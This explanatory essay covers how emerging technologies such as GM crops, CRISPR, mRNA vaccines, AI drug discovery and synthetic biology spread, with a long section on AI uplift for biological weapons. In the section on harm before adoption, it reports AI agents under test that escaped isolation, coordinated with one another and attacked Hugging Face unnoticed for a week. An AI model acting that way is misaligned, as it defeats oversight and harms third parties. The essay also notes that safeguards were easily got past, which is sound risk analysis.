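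Law, markets and acceptance reinforced one another in Europe, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. American crops help to separate these factors, because the same law applied to all of them. In 2004 Monsanto abandoned a modified wheat after growers worried that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. Modified sugar beet had regulatory approval by 2005, but growers waited to plant it until sugar companies would accept it. It then made up about 60% of sugar beet acreage in 2008 and 95% in 2009. In these two cases the buyers mattered more than the regulators or the farmers.

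The continents also differ less in what people eat than in what farmers grow. Each year the EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal, most of them genetically modified, to feed its livestock. Its rules may be loosening. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat some gene-edited plants much like conventionally bred ones.

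### Gene editing in laboratories and hospitals

CRISPR is a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place. An enzyme does the cutting, and a short piece of RNA guides it to the matching sequence. In *Identifying key developments, issues and questions relating to techniques of genome editing*, Newson and Wrigley (2015) describe some earlier ways of making precise changes as "slow and complex". Others required scientists to build a new protein for each target, whereas CRISPR required only a new guide, which a laboratory could order cheaply.

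Researchers took up genome editing almost at once. Four years after the 2012 demonstration, OpenPlant's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes Genome editing* (2016) reported that the council, a British advisory body, had concluded that the technique was already having an "almost unprecedented impact in research". The council's *Emerging biotechnologies* (2012) had said that useful biotechnologies were appearing much more slowly than the public and investors had hoped. Both judgements can be right, since a method can spread through laboratories long before any product made with it reaches a patient.

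Britain approved the first CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, in November 2023. It treats sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders. In the main sickle cell trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe attack of pain.

Vertex, which sells Casgevy, reported that 39 patients had received it outside trials by the end of September 2025, nearly two years after that approval. About 165 had begun the process. The company estimates that tens of thousands of people are eligible.

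The treatment itself explains much of this. Doctors collect stem cells from the patient's blood, sometimes over several visits, and send them to a factory for editing. The patient then has chemotherapy to destroy the old bone marrow, receives the edited cells and spends weeks in hospital. The American list price is $2.2 million. A company can add hospitals and factory space, but it has to make every dose separately. Some patients will also reasonably refuse the chemotherapy because it can cause infertility.

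In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia used gene editing to treat a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a life-threatening inability to process ammonia. Researchers designed, tested and made a therapy for his particular mutation in about six months, without a conventional trial. That speed depended on years of earlier work and on regulators' willingness to act quickly for one very sick child. The case doesn't show how soon hospitals could offer such treatment routinely.

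### Decades of preparation for mRNA vaccines

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries instructions from a cell's genes to the machinery that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine delivers instructions for part of a virus, and the body learns to recognise the resulting protein. In 1990 researchers showed that mRNA injected into mice could produce protein. But the immune system attacked the foreign RNA, which also broke down quickly.

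In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found a way to avoid the immune reaction by altering one of RNA's building blocks. Other teams developed tiny fat bubbles to protect RNA and carry it into cells, and the first medicine to use them won approval in 2018. Research on related coronaviruses had shown which viral protein to copy and how to hold it in the right shape.

All this was in place when Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. A year after vaccinations began, about 56% of the world's people had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. That figure includes older types of vaccine, but billions of the doses were of mRNA vaccines.

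Three conditions shortened the final stage, and most medicines have none of them:

- Governments paid for factories and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturing did not have to wait for the trial results.
- Developers overlapped stages that they usually complete one after another, and regulators reviewed data as they came in.
- The disease was everywhere. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants and needed only 170 cases of Covid-19 for its main result. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long.

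Even so, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and the Pfizer vaccine at first needed storage at about −70°C. Enthusiasm faded once the emergency passed. Only about 23% of American adults took the updated vaccine in the 2024–25 season, and in August 2025 the US government cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

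The pace of 2020 did not become normal. The United States approved an mRNA vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus, in May 2024, and it was the first for any disease other than Covid-19. Scannell warns that averages hide such differences, because a few products are enormously valuable and most new drugs offer only marginal gains. A forecast based on the Covid-19 vaccines would be far too fast for most biotechnology products, though the average drug would have been a badly misleading guide in 2020.

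### Where the years go, and whether AI can save them

Most of the wait for an ordinary medicine comes from the trials that regulators require, rather than from their review of the results. McNamee and Ledley found that drugs aimed at a known target spent 8.4 years in clinical development if research on the target was already mature when trials began, and 11.3 years if it was not. The FDA's review takes 10–12 months, so its new scheme to cut that to one or two would save less than a year.

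Cost then limits use. Soft Machines' *Fulfilling the promises of emerging biotechnologies* cites an estimate that each new medicine costs more than $1 billion to develop, and notes that hard-pressed health systems increasingly resist companies' prices. Cheaper versions of biologics, called biosimilars, can widen use after patents expire. The FDA has approved 81 of them since 2015, but they copy only 20 original products.

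AI has most clearly helped before trials begin. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on that target. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, a stage that often takes several years. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short, and the drug still needed larger trials six years after the project began.

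Trials are still the slowest stage, however. If a medicine takes four years to design, nine to test in people and one to review, making the design stage four times faster only cuts the total from 14 years to 11.

A larger gain would come from choosing better candidates. Scannell argues that laboratory and animal tests often predict results in patients poorly, and that improving these tests matters more than testing many more molecules. If one candidate in ten succeeds, a company pays for nine failures for each medicine. Doubling the success rate would halve the number of candidates needed per medicine, though it wouldn't shorten any single trial.

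The early record is mixed. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is an unusually high share. Only 4 of 10 had passed the second phase, the first serious test of whether a drug works, and that is close to the industry's normal rate. Ten drugs are far too few to be conclusive, but the pattern is what one would expect if Scannell is right. AI had become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, but had not yet shown that it could identify which biological targets matter.

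More recent assessments are somewhat more positive. The IQVIA Institute, a research group within a large health data company, said its 2026 review of drug development found a "credible signal" on AI-enabled programmes. The FDA is also adopting AI tools for its reviews, according to a lawyer quoted by PharmaCircle, though review is already the shortest of the main stages.

Scannell expected AI to have a modest effect in the near term, but he was writing before today's much more capable systems. Their progress weakens his forecast for chemistry and data analysis more than his point about waiting for results in patients. Approval figures will take years to show who is right, because a drug that entered trials at the end of 2026 would reach the market between 2035 and 2038 at the pace McNamee and Ledley measured.

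## Must a technology be widely used to be dangerous?

By late 2025, a few dozen patients had received Casgevy, a gene-editing therapy, outside trials. That number is a fair measure of what gene editing had done for medicine, but not of the risk of misuse, which depends on how many people could use the method to do harm and whether any of them wants to.

### How the two kinds of risk grow

Job loss is a wide-use risk because its size depends on how many employers act alike. If one insurer replaces its claims staff with software, they can look for similar work at other insurers. If every insurer does so within a few years, they can't. Dependence grows in the same way. When a hospital's software fails, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, unless that one relies on the same software. Roughly:

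harm from wide use = number of adopters × intensity of use × harm per unit of use

Each use of a technology tends to do more harm as adoption spreads, because the alternatives disappear. Adoption surveys are the right evidence for these risks. Most American businesses were not yet using AI in the autumn of 2026, so it could not have replaced workers across the economy.

A few-user risk needs a different calculation:

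expected successful attacks per year = people capable of an attack × share of them who try in a year × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people could carry out some attack, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. Now suppose a new tool raises the number of capable people to 100,000, who are just as likely to try but less skilled, so that only one attempt in fifty succeeds. The expected number rises to 0.2 a year, or one every five years. A survey of average adoption would miss this change, because 100,000 people are only about one in 80,000 of the world's population.

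How far a technology spreads therefore matters even when a few users are enough to cause harm, but only its spread among people who might misuse it matters. A company that offers a chatbot to a billion people is also offering it to many people who might misuse it.

A danger that requires only a few users can still be distant. For example, nobody can yet make mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary organisms.

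Harm can also come before a technology has any customers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a prototype for internal use led the attack, and that OpenAI did not know about the break-in for a week.

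### The claim that anyone could engineer biology

Biological weapons are among the most discussed risks that require only a few users, partly because of claims about synthetic biology. This field took shape around 2000 and aimed to make biology easier to engineer by assembling living systems from standard parts. Its founders warned early that the same ease could help people with bad intentions. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) collects many such warnings. In 2003 Drew Endy, a leader of the field, wrote of a "probable inability to control the distribution" of the necessary tools. In 2008 Markus Schmidt, who led a European project on the field's ethics, asked readers to imagine a world in which practically anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage.

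In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's research team made such warnings more concrete by producing a working poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence and DNA ordered from a company. In 2011 China's delegation told members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, that some individuals could already make deadly viruses. An American commission had earlier put a date on its warning of an attack.

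Jefferson and her colleagues, then at King's College London, had spent years attending meetings on synthetic biology, arms control or both. They identified five assumptions that recurred at these meetings and in policy documents, and discussed a draft of their critique with 23 specialists. They call the assumptions "myths", meaning ideas that are widespread and misleading but not simply false.

| Assumption | Main objection |
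|---|---|
| Synthetic biology removes the need for skill, which helps terrorists | Even professional laboratories struggle at every stage |
| Amateur biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge and equipment | Trained biologists do most of the sophisticated amateur work, and many shared laboratories have strict rules |
| Cheap DNA makes it easy to create pathogens | DNA is only a starting material, and turning it into a working virus is hard |
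| Terrorists could design radically new pathogens | In the best-known experiments, researchers had not designed the dangerous result |
| Terrorists want biological weapons that kill on a mass scale | Past attacks were small, and having a pathogen is not the same as having a weapon |

Much of the evidence on skill comes from watching beginners. In iGEM, an annual competition, student teams engineer living cells with help from senior scientists. One student planned to do both computer modelling and experiments, but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. A researcher who followed two other teams saw them repeat many failed experiments, partly because the supposedly standard parts did not work reliably. Members of an amateur group in Manchester found that the hardest part of one project was handling a pipette, the tool for measuring small amounts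 of liquid. The more experienced members said this had taken them weeks to learn.

These cases are good evidence that laboratory work was much harder than the garage image suggested, but weaker evidence of how hard it would be for a determined attacker, who could practise for longer than the one summer a student has.

Jefferson and colleagues' participants also compared synthetic biology with aircraft manufacture. Engineers build planes from well-understood parts, but that doesn't enable a member of the public to build and fly one. Standard parts can make an expert's work more reliable without replacing the expert.

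The critique's argument about cost has held up less well. Jefferson and colleagues noted that made-to-order DNA had cost around 30 cents per unit of sequence since 2008, and doubted that the price would keep falling. It later fell again, and some companies now charge less than a third as much. Their more basic objection did not depend on price, since someone who buys DNA still has to make a functioning organism from it.

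In 2001, researchers trying to make mice infertile for pest control unexpectedly produced a virus that killed even recently vaccinated mice. Jefferson and colleagues conclude that scientists could not design such pathogens to order. The history of the Soviet weapons programme supports this, because its scientists often found that improving one property of a microbe spoiled another. But an accidental result can be as dangerous as a planned one, so the argument is more reassuring about terrorists' designs than about laboratory accidents.

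### What published instructions leave out

The critique relies most on tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up as "we can know more than we can tell." The sociologist Harry Collins divided it into three kinds. The first is knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been, such as a warning that a certain supplier's product often fails. The second is bodily skill, such as a steady hand. The third is collective knowledge, which develops when specialists from different fields work together.

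Kathleen Vogel, who studies biological weapons, interviewed the researchers behind the poliovirus experiment. She found that one crucial step, among the most difficult in the experiment, depended on craft-like techniques and know-how specific to the laboratory. Readers of the published protocols would not have guessed this. The work seemed easy to copy because the genetic sequence was public and companies sold the DNA.

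Her interviews show that a published method can leave out much of what someone needs to repeat the work, but not how many other people had the missing skill or could acquire it. A trained virologist elsewhere might have needed only a few attempts, while an amateur might never have succeeded.

Making a biological weapon also requires much more than making a microbe. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the American, Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes and found that moving from laboratory samples to large quantities could take several years, even with experts available. Each stage needed different specialists, who had to cooperate. The necessary knowledge is mostly held by groups rather than individuals, and governments with large budgets found it hard to build up.

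Between 1990 and 1995, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo secretly made repeated attempts to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. It had money, a well-equipped laboratory and an extensive scientific library. In one attempt, members sprayed material from the roof of their Tokyo headquarters, but both the material and the equipment were badly unsuited to the task. In another, prosecutors said, the sprayer on a vehicle clogged. None of these attempts made anyone ill, and Jefferson and colleagues judge that the cult never took the first substantive step towards an effective biological weapon.

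Aum's failure is strong evidence that equipment and published science are not enough, but poor evidence about what terrorists want. Jefferson and colleagues class the case with attacks meant to cause panic and disruption rather than mass death, but in 1995 the cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. It caused no deaths with biological weapons because it failed, so its record gives no reason to think that similar groups would aim for less than mass death.

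The anthrax letters of 2001 caused at least 22 infections and five deaths in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the sender, unlike Aum, already had years of training, colleagues and legitimate access.

Policy documents seldom discussed any of this. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, found no mention of the term "tacit knowledge" in six influential reports on synthetic biology or biosecurity. The weapons expert Jonathan Tucker wrote about it at length in 2011, and other authors had cited that article five times, compared with 96 for one from 2006 that didn't mention it. (The older article had also had five more years to collect citations.)

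Marris and colleagues suggest that tacit knowledge was inconvenient both for promoters of synthetic biology, who wanted to present biology as increasingly easy to engineer, and for biosecurity specialists, who had reason to emphasise the resulting danger. Marris and colleagues call the concern misplaced as well as exaggerated, because it focused on access to materials and published research and neglected the people and organisations that make science work. Jefferson and colleagues concede a similar bias in their own field, where scholars tend to stress social complexity to justify the need for their expertise.

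### Can tools and services replace experience?

In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, with a co-author, agreed that tacit knowledge was an important barrier to biological weapons. But they described synthetic biology as a "sustained, well-funded assault" on the need for such knowledge, which would remove the barrier if it succeeded.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) give a more recent reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it, and that learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, by their estimate. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills, so inexperience is weak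 protection.

The estimates for basic skills are plausible and fit the Manchester amateurs' experience with pipettes. The argument depends much more on the claim about which skills an attacker would need, which is difficult to check in public because the evidence could itself be dangerous.

Jia and colleagues also cite iGEM, where about 7,500 students now compete each year, as a sign that many people can learn to do this work. Jefferson and colleagues had used the same competition to show how difficult the work was. Both may be right, because students with teachers, colleagues and a proper laboratory can become competent quickly, but someone working alone and in secret would have none of these.

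Technology can also make some skills unnecessary. A laboratory that buys DNA does not have to know how to make it. Automated equipment can repeat a movement more consistently than a beginner, and AI can answer questions that a novice would once have had to ask a colleague. These tools should help most with knowledge that someone could write down. Automation may reduce the need for manual skill, but organising several specialists to work in secret is a separate problem. Companies that provide outside services can also notice and refuse suspicious customers, although a customer refused by one company can try a less careful one.

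Jefferson and colleagues mainly asked what amateurs and terrorists could realistically do, and concluded that it was usually very little. But the risk of catastrophe depends on how the most capable or luckiest few would do. If 99 groups in 100 failed as completely as Aum did, the other one could still cause enormous harm. We therefore shouldn't rely on the typical group's failure, but that doesn't make success likely. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about one in 10,000.

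### What happened when novices used AI

The argument about AI became testable when researchers began to measure uplift, the advantage AI gives people over what they could achieve with other resources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest laboratory trial of uplift so far, conducted in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models ran without the usual filters for dangerous content.

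Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring liquids to growing cells and making a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

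AI made no clear difference to the main outcome, which was completing all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight disadvantage) to 2.62.

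The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

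Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of those using AI never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show a careful hand movement, which is hard to convey in text.

AI had seemed much more impressive in tests on a screen. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether novices could benefit from such knowledge by giving 57 people difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Answers from novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those from novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87).

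Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this does not mean that AI had turned novices into experts. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were failing to get or recognise the models' best answers.

The two studies used models from about the same period, so newer AI cannot be the main reason for the gap between their results. One obvious explanation is that answering questions is much easier than doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a paper from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, provides another. It uses the laboratory trial's chat records and notebooks to examine one task, assembling DNA from a set of pieces. Participants had to choose the right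 pieces and method before they started, which they could do entirely on paper.

Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many of those had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could work, and 12 of them succeeded. The AI often gave wrong advice, so many participants failed at a step that needed no manual skill.

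This weakens the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge keeps novices out. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, a much better rate than the headline results suggest, though 17 still failed. That rate may overstate beginners' ability, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect future trials to find greater uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but better answers from models don't yet show that novices will get better results in a laboratory.

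Even a large uplift would not increase the danger in proportion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and most of the materials, and did not require them to combine their separate tasks into a complete project.

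### What AI developers report

In their safety reports, some AI companies now take the risk more seriously than the novice trials alone would suggest. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as having high capability in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, though it called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly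 help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged the same of Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

These judgements concern a different group from the one in the laboratory trial, from which Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. A person with a technical background could ask better questions and would be more likely to notice a wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training planned responses to difficult virology problems. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. The study took place on paper, so it shows better planning but not success in the laboratory.

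Anthropic's reports are valuable because outsiders cannot run many of the same tests. One weakness is that the company designs the tests, interprets the results and sells the models. It may gain from making a model sound powerful, but it loses customers if it has to restrict one, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

Anthropic's actions are at least consistent with its stated concern. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. It is less certain how well safeguards work in practice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

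In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic blocked the conversations. Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the cases do not amount to weapons programmes. But the users were scientists, whereas policymakers twenty years earlier had worried about amateurs working in garages.

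### How the 2014 critique stands now

Jefferson and colleagues were right about their own time, because officials were describing a capability as if it already existed when professional laboratories found it difficult and amateurs did not have it. Their distinction between a pathogen and a weapon also still holds, because none of the AI trials tested whether anyone could produce a pathogen in large quantities, store it or deliver it, or whether AI can replace the organisation that such work required in the past.

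The point about delivery is weaker for contagious diseases. Aum's failures involved agents that had to reach each victim directly, but an infection that passes between people can spread without further help from an attacker. Jefferson and colleagues argued that simple measures such as masks and hand washing could help contain an outbreak. Covid-19 later killed millions of people despite such measures and vaccines that were developed unusually fast.

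Newer evidence has most weakened the idea that a lack of basic laboratory skills keeps outsiders away. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells in eight weeks, although experts had expected the task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Five of them completed all the central tasks without AI or a teacher. AI advice was often wrong in 2025 but has improved, so a lack of knowledge that can be written down is even less of a barrier. Citing the 2014 critique as proof that the risk is still remote understates the risk, which is the opposite of the mistake made by the officials it criticised.

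The complaint that policy concentrates on the wrong people has held up better. Complete beginners have the most to learn and are easy to recruit for trials, but trained people need much less help to become dangerous. American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and related fields each year. Almost none of these graduates will want to hurt anyone, but the few-user calculation should start with them. The published trials described here have tested people with such training only on written tasks.

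## What does calling a technology "emerging" do in policy?

The word "emerging" leads people to expect large effects, which can make a speculative danger seem close. In the 2000s, warnings about synthetic biology often made this mistake, describing a capability that few people had as if almost anyone would soon have it. The word also places those effects in the future, which can make a present danger seem like something to deal with later. Governments can make this mistake by describing a weapon that armies already use as if it belonged to the future.

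The term "emerging" is vague. In *“Emerging Technologies” Is in Vogue… but Also Vague*, the security researcher Lindsay Rand observes that writers often use it to convey urgency but seldom explain whether they mean that a technology is new, spreading or could be disruptive. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security defined emerging technologies as "any technology that augments or hinders military, intelligence, or other security activities". This definition doesn't mention time, so it would include old technologies such as the rifle.

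### How promises and warnings attract money

Sociologists who study expectations examine how a prediction affects people before anyone knows whether it is true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this approach as looking at the future instead of into it. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats expectations as part of innovation, because they attract interest and investment and give people in a new field a shared idea of what to work on.

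The sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise can keep a field going. Researchers promise a result, such as a cure, and funders give them money and time. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the researchers have to show some progress to win the next round of funding. Audétat (2022) points out in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that this progress can be far from what they first promised, as long as it convinces the funders.

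Audétat recounts Ulrike Felt's study of how newspapers in four countries covered a physics discovery in the late 1980s. Scientists had found materials that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than before. American newspapers wrote about technological dreams and competition with Japan. Newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria speculated far less about applications and took more interest in technical details, although one of the key discoveries had come from a laboratory in Zurich. The discovery itself can't explain these differences, since it was the same everywhere. Physicists in this field were short of money and could use press coverage to negotiate for more, and policymakers could use it to justify their choices.

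Warnings can attract attention in the same way. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assessed 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. The figure spread through newspapers, television and social media. Researchers later examined about 200 reports on the future of work from 2013 to 2018, two-thirds of them published in the last two years of that period. Audétat attributes this surge to the excitement the Oxford estimate helped create. The timing fits, but AI was also improving quickly in those years, which would have prompted some of the reports anyway. A 2014 report from the Pew Research Center, in which experts expected new jobs to balance the losses, received almost no coverage. Audétat suggests this was because it lacked a striking number.

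The attention a technology gets is therefore a poor guide to its importance. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public debate about automation. Programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery, arguably affected factories more, but few people outside factories had heard of them.

This research can show who gains from a warning, but not whether the warning is true. Audétat grouped general artificial intelligence with the colonisation of Mars as stories that had spread despite having little to do with the science. The journal accepted the article on December 2, 2022, two days after ChatGPT came out. AI systems have since become far more general than most experts then expected, though the people who had promised this did gain attention and money from it.

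A field's disappointments can also mislead. Brown and Michael studied the transplanting of animal organs into people, which had attracted great hopes and then serious doubts. Patients' immune systems might reject an organ that was too different from a human one, and the two species were still similar enough that an animal virus might infect the patient. In January 2022, nearly two decades after their article, surgeons in Baltimore gave a living patient a heart from a genetically modified pig, and he survived for two months. The field was still advancing, though far more slowly than the early promises had suggested.

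### When "if" turns into "then"

The Oxford estimate described a risk, but one headline stated as fact that 47% of all jobs "will be automated by 2034". In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objects to a similar move in ethical debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. A writer starts a sentence with something that might become possible and ends it with a consequence that demands attention now, treating the possibility as a certainty.

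One argument Nordmann uses as an example starts from the reasonable premise that if medicine could ever stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to letting people die. It then drops the question of how likely the research is to succeed, and concludes that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder.

Another example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words through brain signals. Users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, by 2006. The minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, the devices might be as fast as natural speech by 2020. But two measurements are not enough to tell whether growth is exponential or linear. Natural speech runs at roughly 750 letters a minute. The devices would reach that speed in about 2013 if their speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years,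 but would need more than 600 years if it kept rising by the same amount each year.

In 2023 two American research teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop's date was therefore too early, but the goal was much closer than Nordmann implied. Nordmann had better reason to doubt that a machine could read thoughts, since these implants detect a person's attempts to speak.

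Nordmann accepts some talk of the future, but objects when people skip checking whether a predicted trend is real. Philosophers can use an impossible scenario to examine what people value, provided that nobody mistakes it for a forecast. Nordmann also accepts warnings about global warming, because scientists and politicians first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

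Discussing a speculative scenario uses up ethicists' time, even if the scenario itself is harmless. Nordmann and Rip (2009) argue in *Mind the gap revisited* that this time is limited, and that debating mind-reading machines takes it away from existing technology. They give the example of deep-brain stimulation, which they thought ethicists writing about nanotechnology had largely overlooked. Its implanted electrodes relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but can also alter a patient's mood or personality. They also note that a technology's most enthusiastic promoters are often the first to call for ethical debate about it, because the debate makes their predictions seem more credible.

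The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the concern about speculation was a distraction, and that ethicists should work on whatever matters most, whether or not it has happened yet. Roache argued that a rule against speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance while they were still choosing what to develop. Roache also noted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be severe enough.

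The two sides are closer than they appear, since both want to spend attention where it does the most good. Roughly:

value of working on a danger now = probability × size of the harm × share of the harm that work now would prevent

Suppose, with invented figures, that a remote danger has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm, while a present one is certain to cause 50. The remote danger's expected harm is 100 units, twice that of the present one, which favours Roache. But if nobody yet knows how to prevent more than 1% of the remote harm, work on it prevents at most one expected unit, while work that prevents a tenth of the present harm prevents five. If early work could also prevent a tenth of the remote harm, it would prevent ten expected units and be the better choice. The disagreement is therefore often about whether anyone can do something useful about the remote danger yet.

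Nordmann's treatment of AI shows how the objection can go too far. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption, so the alternative was worth considering. Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. But in that passage Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility. Twenty years later AI systems prove famous mathematical conjectures, and few people would say that considering it wasted attention.

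Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, accepts speculation about future technologies as long as writers make clear how much anyone knows about them. He treats such speculation as exploratory philosophy, separate from applied ethics. This approach would answer much of Nordmann's complaint and still allow the scenarios that Roache wanted to discuss. It is harder to follow in politics, where a warning attracts less attention if it comes with a full account of its uncertainty.

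### Weapons that armies already use

Tahir Mahmood Azad, a specialist in missiles and nuclear strategy, makes the opposite complaint in *Strategic Studies and Its Vocabulary* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). His main example is hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. Russia has fired its Kinzhal missile at Ukraine, and both Russia and China have deployed hypersonic gliders that may carry nuclear warheads. Yet NATO still classed hypersonic systems as emerging at a research symposium in October 2024.

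NATO formally adopted the category of "emerging and disruptive technologies" in 2019 and included it in its main strategy document in 2022. The category now covers nine areas. Quantum technology, new materials and biotechnology are broad fields of research, while hypersonics and communications networks are closer to particular weapons or equipment. The other four are space, AI, autonomy, and energy and propulsion. Azad objects that the category groups a missile that Russia has used in combat with a speculative link between soldiers' brains and computers.

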